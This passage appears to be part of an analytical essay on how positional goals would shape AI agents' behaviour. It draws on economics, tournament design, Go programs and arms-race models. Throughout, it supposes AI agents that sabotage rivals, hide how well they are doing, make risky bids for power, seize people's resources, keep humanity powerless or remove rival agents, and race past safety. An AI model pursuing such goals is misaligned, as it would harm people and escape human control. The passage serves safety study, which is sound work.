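An agent acting alone in a group of ten must destroy more than 9 units for each unit it could have gained, while the threshold for a coalition of five is only 1 unit. This calculation is again illustrative, and it assumes that the members can trust each other to contribute their share. Konrad's reasoning is therefore less reassuring about AI agents if they can coordinate well, for instance because they are copies of the same model.

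### Sabotage for money

Agents with absolute goals will also sabotage each other if money depends on rank. The economist Edward Lazear made this point about workers in 1989. Suppose a firm promotes whichever employee produces the most. An employee who only wants the higher salary can get it by working harder or by making a colleague's work worse, and will do both. The gain from a little more sabotage is the increase in the chance of promotion multiplied by the pay gap. Each employee increases sabotage until that gain no longer outweighs the drawbacks.

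Lazear concluded that firms might do better to narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay. A narrower gap weakens the incentive to work as well as the incentive to sabotage, but Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, judges that it is likely to benefit organisations where sabotage is widespread. Lazear also noted that the telephone company AT&T used to choose its president from its subsidiaries rather than its head office. Candidates at the head office apparently undermined each other more, because they worked in the same place.

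Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the theory in an experiment published in 2005. Groups of four participants competed for prizes by rank, and each chose how much to work and how much to sabotage the others. The experimenters set the prizes in some groups, and a fifth participant acting as the employer set them in others. As Lazear had predicted, larger prizes for the winner led to more work and more sabotage. Participants sabotaged each other more when the employer set the prizes, especially when the employer set them low, probably because some wanted to punish the employer by destroying output. In a later experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch let employers and workers talk to each other. Sabotage fell because they agreed on smaller pay gaps in return for higher output. It also fell when the instructions described the participants as employees and used the word "sabotage".

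Sport provides evidence from outside the laboratory. When the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls. A 2009 change to the rules of judo let fighters obstruct an opponent's attack once without a penalty. According to Amegashie, a study of 1,422 fights at world championships found considerably more obstruction after the change. Weaker fighters were more likely to obstruct, especially against stronger opponents. But it isn't clear that any of this behaviour was positional, since athletes may want to win for money and fame rather than for its own sake.

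The possibility of sabotage also discourages people from doing well. If the leader attracts the most attacks, a contestant has reason to avoid taking an early lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments on three-person contests in which participants sabotaged the early leader more heavily. Everyone worked less at the start because they expected this, and people worked harder when the experimenters kept the early results secret. A capable AI agent might similarly hide how well it is doing, whether it wants to be first or only wants the prize for coming first.

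A difference-based goal doubles what an employee has at stake in a contest like this. If two employees compete for a promotion and the pay gap is $100, an employee with an absolute goal has $100 at stake. An employee with a difference-based goal has $200 at stake, because winning would put her $100 ahead and losing would put her $100 behind. She will behave as if the pay gap were twice as wide, and since wider gaps produced more sabotage in the experiments, we should expect more of it from her. Halving the gap would reduce her stake to what an employee with an absolute goal had before, but it would not affect an employee who cared only about having the higher salary, however small the difference.

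In one of Amegashie's own models, once the prize passes a certain threshold, any further increase goes entirely into sabotage, and productive effort stays the same. Two contestants first decide how much effort to put into making the other's work harder, and then compete for the prize. Up to the threshold, they don't sabotage each other at all. A positional goal that pushed the stake above the threshold would therefore do damage without producing any extra work. Other models, including Lazear's, predict that both sabotage and productive effort would rise.

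Willingness to sabotage doesn't always help an agent win. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) models a knockout tournament with two "hawks", who sabotage, and two "doves", who refuse to. Each hawk meets a dove in the first round, and the winners play for the prize. A dove expects to use fewer resources in the final because it won't use any on sabotage. Reaching the final is therefore worth more to a dove, so it tries harder in the first round. In one of Klunover's examples, a dove wins the tournament 53.4% of the time. However, the hawks and doves in the model value the prize equally. If the hawks had difference-based goals, they would care more about winning, which could outweigh the doves' advantage.

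### Sabotage for rank alone

*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014) tested whether people will sabotage others when rank brings them no money. The researchers recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon and put them in groups of three, which changed after each of ten rounds. In each round, every student received the same fixed wage, worth one euro, and had two minutes to turn numbers into letters using a key. The task was deliberately dull, and students could read a magazine instead.

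Some students never learned how the others had done, and some saw everyone's scores at the end of each round. In two further versions, students could pay five cents a point to change the scores after seeing them. In the first, they could buy up to 20 extra points for themselves, and in the second, they could take up to 20 points from each of the other two students. The table gives the average scores from the versions that showed only the scores, without the medals and donkey hats that the experimenters added in others.

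| What students could do | Score from work | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Work without seeing others' scores | 23.15 | 23.15 |
| See others' scores | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| See scores and buy points for themselves | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| See scores and take points from others | 25.51 | 25.09 |

Showing the scores raised output by a quarter, although nobody earned anything by it. The share of students who did no work fell from 7.8% to 0.6%. When sabotage was possible, this share rose to 8.2% and most of the gain in output disappeared.

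Sabotage directly caused little of this damage. It lowered each student's score by only about 0.4 points on average, while the scores students earned from their own work were 3.3 points lower than when they could see the scores but not change them. Students who never sabotaged anyone worked less than the rest, even in rounds when nobody had attacked them. Charness and colleagues attribute this to the demoralising effect of working in a hostile environment.

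The amounts that students paid were also small. Judging by the average scores, a student spent about four cents per round on extra points for themselves or about two cents on taking points from others, out of a wage of one euro. The rule for difference-based agents would predict less spending on sabotage, because in a group of three, gaining a point helps against both rivals, while taking a point from one rival helps only against that rival. But each student had only one of the two options, so nobody had to choose between them.

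This is better evidence of positional motives than the experiments with prizes, because a student who cared only about money would never have paid for sabotage. But it doesn't show that all the saboteurs wanted a higher rank for its own sake. Some may have wanted to look good, since later group members could see how often a student had come first or last. Others may have been taking revenge blindly, since victims never learned who had attacked them. Klunover reports that only about half of those who could sabotage others did so. Positional concern also varied widely among the students in Costa Rica.

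The experiment also suggests that the reference group matters. Students were less likely to sabotage schoolmates than students from other schools, but more likely to buy extra points for themselves when competing with schoolmates, so they seem to have wanted to beat their schoolmates without hurting them.

### Ranking agents that never meet

Organisers of competitions between AI agents can unintentionally create a reason for sabotage, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers have long held tournaments between submitted programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every program plays every other, and the organisers usually reward those with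 the highest total scores.

Oesterheld imagines adding one option to such a tournament. Occasionally, a program can remove 100 points from its opponent's score without losing any itself, and the opponent can't detect this and so can't retaliate. If the organisers paid entrants in proportion to their programs' points, nobody would have a reason to use the option. If they rewarded rank instead, everyone would have a reason to use it every time, even if it meant giving up a few points, because the opponent might otherwise finish higher.

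He suspects that this problem is minor in the simple games that most tournaments have used, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. More complex environments may offer many. The number of entrants also matters, for the reason Konrad gave. With two entrants the contest is zero-sum, while in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a serious rival. But if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, each of their meetings is effectively a two-player contest.

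His solution is to divide the entrants at random into two groups. Programs in group A play only against programs in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. A program then can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent, because opponents are never in the same ranking. Academic conferences can take a similar precaution in peer review. A referee might mark down a paper that is competing with their own, so conferences can send the paper to someone who isn't competing with it.

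With the division, each program meets only about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable guide to how good it is. Anyone who has the programs could also undo the division by running a tournament with all of them and publishing a single ranking. If that ranking brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to submit programs that hurt their opponents. Oesterheld suggests that organisers could publish less detailed results to make this harder.

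Dividing the field removes the reward for sabotage, so it should be enough to stop agents that want only the prize. It also stops a positional agent that compares itself only with its own group, because it never plays against those rivals and so can't harm them during play. It wouldn't stop an agent whose reference group included its opponents, because that agent would still want them to lose points even though their losses no longer affected its official rank. If a model kept harming opponents at a loss to itself after being told that only its own group counted, organisers could rule out the prize as its reason, provided that it had understood and believed the rules.

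## When a positional goal weakens the drive for resources

Positional goals make agents spend more in contests, but in other situations they can remove agents' reason to gain resources at all. An agent that wants to be first needs somebody to beat, and once nobody can catch it, more resources don't improve its rank. A superintelligence that only wanted to be first might therefore be safer than one that wanted as much as possible, because at some point it would have enough. Economists and Go programmers have published results that bear on this argument, but the calculations about AI agents in this section are illustrative.

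### An agent without rivals

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with no competitors could still want everything within reach. A share-based agent in that situation would already have 100% of the total, whether it held one unit or a billion, so it would gain nothing by getting more.

Other positional goals are less reassuring. A rank-based agent's score, (L + ½E) / N, is undefined when there is nobody to compare with (N = 0), so the agent's behaviour would depend on how its designers or its training handled that case. A difference-based agent might treat the average holdings of others as zero when there are no others. Its lead would then equal its own holdings, and it would seek as much as possible, like an agent with an absolute goal.

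A share-based agent with no rivals still has a reason to accumulate resources unless it is confident that none will appear later. If a newcomer could arrive with 100 units, the agent would need 900 to keep 90% of the total. Preventing anyone from creating a rival might take fewer resources, but it would stop people from building other AI systems.

### How large a lead is enough

The game of Go lets us compare rank-based and difference-based goals in real AI systems. Two players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins, however small the margin. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors maximise their chance of winning and ignore the margin. Morandin, Amato and colleagues note in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) that when these programs are ahead, they choose suboptimal moves and often win by only a little.

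Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a program to maximise its lead instead. On a small board, it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times, it lost because it tried to widen its lead in a balanced position when it could have settled for a narrow win. Morandin and colleagues had expected this kind of problem. For example, a program that maximises its expected lead will give up a certain half-point win for a 10% chance of winning by 60 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5, because the gamble's average lead is 1.5 points. But the program's defeats may be due as much to poor training as to its goal, since it stopped improving early.

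A Go program's lead only has to last until the game ends, but an agent that wants to stay first indefinitely needs a margin of safety. Suppose the agent is certain to lose first place if it is level with its strongest rival, and each unit of lead halves the chance of being overtaken. Gaining each unit also means giving up 1% of the value of first place. The sixth unit cuts the chance from 3.1% to 1.6%, which is worth slightly more than that sacrifice. The seventh would cut it by only 0.8 percentage points, which is worth less, so the agent stops at a lead of six.

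This changes little if resources are cheaper. If each unit cost only a millionth of the value of first place, the agent would stop at 19. However, the result depends on how quickly a growing lead reduces the chance of being overtaken. If a lead of k units left a 1 in k + 1 chance, the agent would stop at 9 units when each cost 1% of the value of first place, but at 999 when each cost a millionth.

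The agent also has to grow as fast as its strongest rival. If the rival gains 10 units a year, the agent must gain 10 as well, and doing so means giving up 10% of the value of first place every year. It would give up almost as much to stop the rival from growing, so even an agent that wants a lead of only six units can have a strong reason to hold others back.

### Comparing like with like

An agent with an absolute goal also stops acquiring resources if its goal has a limit. Suppose it wants at least 100 units, and each spare unit halves the chance of falling short but reduces the payoff by 1% of the value of success. By the same arithmetic, it stops at 106. A fair comparison of positional and absolute goals must therefore use goals that are both limited or both unlimited.

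| What the agent wants | Strongest rival has 100 | Strongest rival has 200 | Strongest rival has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 units | Stops at 106 | Stops at 106 | Stops at 106 |
| More than its strongest rival | Stops at 106 | Stops at 206 | Stops at 6 |
| As many units as possible | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |
| The largest possible lead | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |

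The agents in the first two rows stop accumulating resources because their goals have limits. A positional goal only makes the stopping point depend on rivals, so the second agent wants less than the first when its rivals are weak and more when they are strong. The agents in the last two rows have equal reason to accumulate, because an extra unit adds one to the holdings of one agent and one to the lead of the other. But only the agent that wants a lead gains when a rival loses something.

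Designers can cap the value of a larger lead in a difference-based goal. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program that scores outcomes by whether it wins, plus a bonus for its margin. In one version of the formula, winning is worth 2 more than losing. The first 19 points of lead add 0.25, the next 19 add only 0.10, and the total bonus cannot exceed 0.5. The program therefore has some reason to increase its lead, but little reason to pursue an enormous but unlikely one.

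### Leaders play safe and others gamble

An agent that is safely first has nothing to gain from a gamble, but the agents behind it may gain a lot. In an example from Oesterheld's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a tournament rewards only the top few programs. A reliable score of 90 would put an entrant between 10th and 20th, so it may prefer a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first, even with a 90% chance of scoring nothing and coming last.

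In *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, Robson (1992) studied people who care about both wealth and rank. An extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are, so they would normally refuse a fair bet, one that neither gains nor loses money on average. But a person might accept such a bet if winning would take her past four people and losing would drop her behind only one.

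An earlier version, Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, gives the exact condition. In the simplest case, a person with wealth w accepts small fair bets if

u″(w) + kf′(w) > 0

Here u is the utility of wealth alone, k is the weight on rank, and f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w. The first term is negative and represents ordinary caution. The second is positive where f(w) rises with w. If most people have middling wealth, the gamblers all come from the lower half, but the very poorest refuse because they can't afford to lose. If each level of wealth has fewer people than the one below, nobody gambles. An agent that cared only about rank would lack this caution, so it would accept small fair bets wherever the second term was positive.

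Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, finds that the poorest may be the most willing to gamble. In his model, people start with different amounts of wealth and spend part of it competing for prizes that depend on rank. A poor contestant can expect only a low prize, so moving up is worth a great deal to her. In one example, starting wealth is spread evenly from 1 to 5. When the prizes range from 0.25 to 0.75, nobody accepts a fair bet. When they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the poorest 36% (those with less than 2.44) accept one. Greater inequality in starting wealth tends to reduce gambling, because the contestants are less evenly matched. A company that gave nearly all its computing power to its best-performing agent might therefore encourage its weaker agents to take risks, particularly if all its agents were about equally good.

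Weightlifters must announce in advance how much they will try to lift, so researchers can measure how much risk they take. Genakos and Pagliero found in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* that those just behind the leaders took greater risks. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, reported that risk-taking increased down to sixth place and that athletes nearer the bottom were more cautious. Perhaps they were cautious because no lift they could plausibly manage would have won them a medal.

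Risk doesn't always pay, even if only the winner gets anything. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, compare options that all yield 1 unit on average:

- The safe option always yields 1.
- The moderate gamble yields 1.5 two times out of three, and otherwise nothing.
- The long shot yields 2.5 one time out of three, and otherwise 0.25.

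Against one rival that plays safe, the moderate gamble wins two thirds of the time and the long shot one third, so an agent that wants to win should take the moderate gamble. Against nine rivals that all play safe, the long shot still wins a third of the time, while playing safe wins only one time in ten. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that if many sufficiently large groups compete separately and only the winners have offspring, the options that spread are those with the best chance of very high results.

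Leaders also can't always play safe. A sailor who is behind in a race may do better to take a different course from the leader, even one she expects to be slower, because following the leader won't get her past. Rtischev describes a model in which a firm that is behind likewise leaves the existing market to develop a risky substitute, and the leader then switches to the substitute too.

### What this means for a risky bid for power

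Suppose ten agents hold 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 91 units of resources. One of them can make a bid for power that would leave it with 110 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, without changing what the others hold. The table shows how likely success must be for the agent to try, assuming their ranking would never change without the bid.

| Agent's present place | Absolute or difference-based goal | Rank-based goal | Wants only to be first |
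|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, with 100 units | 91% | Never tries | Never tries |
| 2nd, with 99 units | 90% | 89% | Any chance |
| 8th, with 93 units | 85% | 22% | Any chance |

The difference-based agent is as cautious as the absolute one, because the bid changes its lead and its holdings by the same amount. This would change if a successful bid also reduced its rivals' holdings. The rank-based agent in eighth place is much less cautious. It could lose 93 units, but it cares only about rank, and it is ahead of only two other agents, so it can fall at most two places.

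A rank-based goal might therefore make the strongest agent safer and weaker ones more dangerous. Weaker agents are less likely to succeed at gaining power, and one with a 5% chance would not try if its goal were to rank as high as possible. It would try if it wanted only to be first, and even a failed attempt could do a lot of damage.

### Who is in the reference group

An agent that compares itself only with other AI agents, as in the vending arena, can still have a reason to take people's resources. Suppose two agents have 20 units each, and people own 10 units that either agent could take. An agent with an absolute goal gains 10 by taking them. An agent with a difference-based goal has twice as much at stake, because it ends up 10 ahead if it takes them and 10 behind if its rival does. People might then lose what they own because two AI agents were competing with each other.

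If the agent's reference group includes people, their weakness is part of its goal, and how much it wants depends on whether it compares itself with individuals or with humanity as a whole. Suppose people hold 1,000 units in total, and the richest person has 20. An agent that wants to be richer than any individual by a margin of six can stop at 26. People might be able to give such an agent enough to satisfy it. An agent that wants more than everyone combined, by the same margin, needs 1,006 units if it takes nothing from people. If it takes all its units from people, it needs 503, which leaves them with 497.

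The reference group might also include the agent's own copies. An agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible has reason to copy itself, because each copy will make more. An agent that wants to be first itself may be reluctant to do so, because each copy would be an equally capable rival. It has no such reluctance if it counts its copies' holdings as its own.

### Removing rivals or keeping them beneath it

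An agent can get ahead of a rival by removing it (for example, by shutting it down) or by keeping it weaker than itself. Suppose A has 8 units of resources, B has 10 and C has 2. A can remove B and take all 10 of its units, or take 6 and leave B with 4.

| A's goal | Now | Remove B | Keep B beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents below A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A's place from the top | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
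| A's share of the total | 40% | 90% | 70% |

If A wants as many agents as possible below it, it will keep B in existence. Wiping out humanity would leave such an agent with fewer agents below it, and it might even create many weak agents to outrank. People would survive but could remain powerless forever, which Carlsmith also counts as a catastrophe.

If A cares only about its place from the top, the two options are equally good. The rank formula used earlier also rates them equally, because A gets the top score in both cases. But the two measures differ when A isn't first. If A stayed second and removed C, its place from the top wouldn't change, but its score under the formula would fall from ½ to 0 because it would now be last.

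If A wants the largest share, it will remove B, because everything B keeps reduces A's share. A would prefer to keep B only if B's work produced more than 40 extra units for A.

*The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (Staab 2020) shows how a ranking can benefit both sides. In its model, members of a group meet in pairs for tasks such as hunting, which succeed only if one leads and the other follows. Suppose the leader gets 3, the follower gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same role. Without a way to decide who leads, they choose at random and get 0.75 each on average. If the richer one always leads, even the follower does better. Staab finds that members of a perfectly equal group will gamble with what they have to create differences that settle who leads.

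The leader in Staab's model needs a follower, so it has a reason to keep its rivals alive. An AI agent that could do both jobs itself would not have this reason. It might still keep others around if, like Gallow's random agent, it favoured having more choices to make.

A leader that cares only about its place from the top may also prefer to remove a rival, because a rival that no longer exists can't overtake it. A rival six units behind has a 1.6% chance of overtaking the leader. If the leader faces that risk every year, it is more likely than not to lose first place within 50 years. But trying to remove a rival is also risky, and a leader would avoid it if it was likely to fail and would lose first place as a result.

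## Arms races and agreements between rivals

An agent that wants to be six units ahead of a rival with 100 can stop at 106 if the rival is passive. But if the rival also wants to be six units ahead, it will go on to 112, the first agent will go on to 118, and the race will never end. However, states also race when they only want to keep what they have, and agents with absolute goals could do the same.

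### Richardson's model

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed the classic model of arms races between the two world wars. He assumed that a country arms faster the more its rival has, because it feels threatened, and more slowly the more it already has, because arms are expensive to maintain. A country may also have a grievance that would make it arm against an unarmed rival. If x is its own stock and y its rival's, then

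change in x = dy − fx + g

where d measures how strongly it reacts to its rival, f how much its own stock holds it back, and g the grievance. The stock stops changing when x equals (d/f)y + g/f. Let k stand for d/f, and suppose that g/f is 10. Each side then wants 10 more than k times its rival's stock.

If both sides have the same k, and it is below 1, they settle at 10/(1 − k) units each, which is 20 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9. Suppose each side adjusts once a year to what its rival had the year before. With a k of 0.5, their stocks go from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20. With a k of 1, they go from 10 to 20, 30 and 40, and keep rising without limit.

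If the two sides have different values of k, the race settles only if the product of those values is less than 1, which is Richardson's stability condition. One positional agent is therefore not enough to cause an endless race. Suppose B always wants 10 more than A has, so its k is 1, while A wants 10 plus half of what B has, so its k is 0.5. B settles at 40 and A at 30. If B's k were also 0.5, each would settle at 20. If both wanted a lead of 10, the race would have no limit.

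Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think. An agent that plans ahead could foresee where the race was going and hold back or try to reach an agreement. But economic damage may not be enough to stop a race. In *Economics of the Arms Race*, Green judged that the damage from the superpowers' race was not serious enough to halt it.

### Racing out of fear

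Fear makes k positive, just as a wish for rank does. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, older theories treat arms races as an action–reaction process that starts from a real or perceived threat. In an illustrative case, two agents want only to keep what they have, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force to win. Each agent then needs half its rival's stock to be safe, so k is 0.5. If an attacker needs only slightly more force than the defender, k is close to 1. Two agents with absolute goals could then build up nearly as much as two agents that want to be first.

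Families buying cars face a similar problem. Frank (2004) observes in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* that someone driving a 2,500-pound Honda Civic shares the road with sport utility vehicles weighing 6,000 pounds or more. If one of these hits the Civic, the Civic's driver is roughly five times as likely to die. A family that doesn't envy its neighbours might therefore still buy a heavier car, which would make the road more dangerous for everyone in a lighter one.

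Frank (2008) argues in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* that races over consumption and military races arise under very similar conditions. If some job candidates start to wear expensive tailored suits, the others have to match them or become less likely to get the job. Once everyone has a better suit, each candidate has the same chance as before but less money. The candidates would gain from a limit on spending, just as two equally matched nations would gain from an arms control agreement. But job candidates can rarely negotiate such a limit, so Frank proposes a tax on consumption instead.

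The blog post *Frankly Dumb* (2008) replies that a job candidate's dress and punctuality are some evidence of how well she will work, so spending on them isn't pure waste. It also warns that once governments limit competition, people will lobby for limits that favour themselves, and that this lobbying could waste far more than the spending on suits did. Rivals negotiating an arms treaty would likewise each prefer terms that restrict the other side more.

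In his earlier paper on positional externalities, Frank explains why nations race in arms rather than in everything. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel discomfort, but a country with fewer arms could lose its independence. An illustrative calculation shows how much this difference matters. Two countries each divide 100 units between arms and consumption. Each subtracts some fraction of its rival's arms from its own, and does the same for consumption. Each then tries to maximize the product of the two results.

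| Weight on rival's arms | Weight on rival's consumption | Each country's arms | Each country's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, both countries would do better by their own standards if they agreed to spend 50 on arms. In the last row, the two comparisons offset each other, as they would for housing and leisure, and arms spending returns to 50. This no longer holds if arms take something from the rival, in which case a positional goal raises the stakes, as it did in contests for a prize.

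### Racing to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

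A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that e could be greater than 1, meaning a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, but leave such teams out of their analysis.

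In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds that amount of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1 time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

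s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Greater enmity and more teams both reduce safety. The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team's capability is public. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter twice as much as differences in safety. The first four rows come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, and the last extends their model.

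| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 2 | 50% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams to a race can make it safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only the less capable teams skimp on safety. When capability affects who wins much more than skimping does, adding teams makes it less likely that a team that skimped will win.

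A team with an absolute goal can have an enmity of 1 without hating its rivals. Suppose the winner gets a prize of 1, and a team gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster. A team that cares only about its own holdings is then indifferent between losing and disaster, so its enmity is 1. Agents with absolute goals would therefore also race. They would have less reason to race if the losers shared in the benefits, because a team with an absolute goal that got half as much from a rival's success as from its own would have an enmity of 0.5.

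If two teams each have a relative weight of β, a rival's success is worth −β to a team that gets nothing from it, so that team's enmity is 1 + β. A purely difference-based team has an enmity of 2 and prefers disaster to its rival's success, because disaster leaves them level, at least if it doesn't also value its own survival. Sharing the benefits also does less to calm a positional team. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, enmity is still 1 for a team with a β of 0.5 and 2 for a purely difference-based team.

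Switching from an absolute goal to a difference-based one raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 56% when each team knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, the risk stays at 42%, because a weaker team that would rather have a disaster than lose can do no more than give up all its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team only has to keep its own safety level from exceeding its lead in capability, just as it would against a rival with an enmity of 1, which is indifferent between losing and a disaster.

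Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest when no one knows any team's capabilities, and that at an enmity of 1, public information is generally at least as dangerous as private information. Neither result holds for the two difference-based teams, for whom public information is safest.

The effect of information also depends on how the race works. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) points out that in the original model the slightest lead guarantees victory. In the paper's draft model, luck also plays a part, and the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut more corners. Unless small leads are very decisive, public information is often safer than private information. Enmity, by contrast, still increases the risk, particularly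 when small leads are decisive or when much of the danger comes from the loser's system.

### Do states want to gain more than others?

Political scientists argued about positional goals in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with states in place of AI agents. Liberal institutionalists held that states care mainly about their absolute gains and can often cooperate. Realists, who emphasise that no government stands above states to protect them, replied that a state will turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more. Joseph Grieco gave the realist view a formula in 1988. If V is a state's own payoff and W its partner's, its utility is

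U = V − c(W − V)

where c measures its sensitivity to the gap. This is the mixed goal again, with a relative weight of c/(1 + c), so a state with a c of 1 has a β of 0.5.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that both sides explained behaviour by assuming different preferences, when they should have looked at the constraints that states face. In his model, states that want only absolute gains act as if they cared about relative gains when they would lose little enough by using force.

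A simpler example than Powell's shows how this can happen. A and B have absolute goals and hold 10 units each. An agreement would leave A with 12 and B with 16. Afterwards, whichever has more can attack and take everything the other has. If an attack uses up 15 units, B would be worse off attacking, so A signs and ends up with 12. If an attack uses up 5, B would attack and A would lose everything, so A refuses. A would still sign an agreement that left both with 14, because neither could then overpower the other. Two purely difference-based agents would gain nothing from that agreement, since neither would be ahead.

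The political science blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares states' concern for relative gains with how economists treat firms. A firm behaves differently under competition than as a monopolist, but economists assume that it wants to maximise profit in both cases. In the same way, a state's concern for relative gains should be explained by its security rather than assumed. Similarly, an AI agent that turns down an unequal deal may want a lead for its own sake, or it may fear what its partner would do with one. Making attacks harder would change the agent's answer if it was acting out of fear, but not if it wanted the lead for its own sake.

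The post also argues that all gains in bargaining are relative, because when two states divide something, one can get more only if the other gets less. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border, which left India with less than it wanted. The post treats any later goodwill as a dividend, separate from the division itself. But the dividend is what matters here, because a difference-based goal can change an agent's choices only when the total can grow or shrink.

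Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that some states might seek relative gains but denied that this would usually prevent cooperation. He found that it prevents cooperation between two states, but does so much less among more. It also matters less when the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In the build-or-sabotage game, where two absolute agents both do best by building, a positional concern made no difference until β passed 0.5.

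Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results two years later. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' arguments, and that Powell had left out other reasons why states might be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal responded by proving again, without the assumptions Grieco had questioned, that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows.

### Which agreements positional rivals will accept

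The mixed goal makes it easy to calculate how numbers affect cooperation. Suppose an agreement gives A a gain of a and B a gain of b, compared with what each would have without it. If there are only two agents and each has a relative weight of β, A gains overall if a is more than βb, and B gains if b is more than βa. Both accept only if

β < a/b < 1/β

If each of n agents compares itself with the average of the others, B's gain matters only 1/(n − 1) as much to A, so the range runs from β/(n − 1) to (n − 1)/β. These formulas and the figures below are illustrative calculations.

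| β | Acceptable a/b with two agents | Acceptable a/b with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Any |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 0.04 to 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.06 to 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 1 | None | 0.11 to 9 |

If there are only two agents and both are purely difference-based, no agreement can benefit both. In a group of ten, two agents can both benefit, and either still comes out ahead if the other gains almost nine times as much as it does. For example, if A and B gain 9 units each, each improves its lead over the average of the others by 8, and the lead of each of the eight outsiders falls by 2. The outsiders therefore have reason to block the agreement or make their own. If all ten agents paired up and made the same deal, nobody's lead would change.

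Snidal's result is therefore encouraging for alliances and trade deals, but not for an agreement that everyone has to join, such as a worldwide limit on dangerous research. If all the parties are purely difference-based and compare themselves with each other, such an agreement can't benefit them all, however many there are. Having more parties also helps less when a few agents are far ahead of the rest. If A compares itself only with B, their range is as narrow as if the other eight didn't exist. Snidal likewise thought that relative gains could affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states were the most important.

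Below a β of 1, two agents can always find an acceptable agreement if they can divide the gains as they like. Suppose that sharing data would give A 9 units and B 3. With a β of 0.5, B would refuse, because A's gain would count as a loss of 4.5 for B. If A gave B 2 of its units, the gains would be 7 and 5, and both would accept. Without such transfers, B might even prefer war to peace. If a war would destroy 6 of A's units and 2 of B's, A's loss would count as a gain of 3 for B, which is more than the 2 units B would lose.

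Which arms treaties rivals will accept also depends on the form their positional goals take. Suppose A has 100 missiles and B has 60. They could each scrap half, leaving A with 50 and B with 30, or each scrap 40, leaving A with 60 and B with 20. Neither treaty changes their ranks. Scrapping half keeps A's share of the total at 62.5% but cuts its lead from 40 to 20. Scrapping 40 each keeps the lead at 40 but raises A's share to 75%. If both sides care about their lead in missiles, A will oppose the first treaty, and if both care about their share, B will oppose the second.

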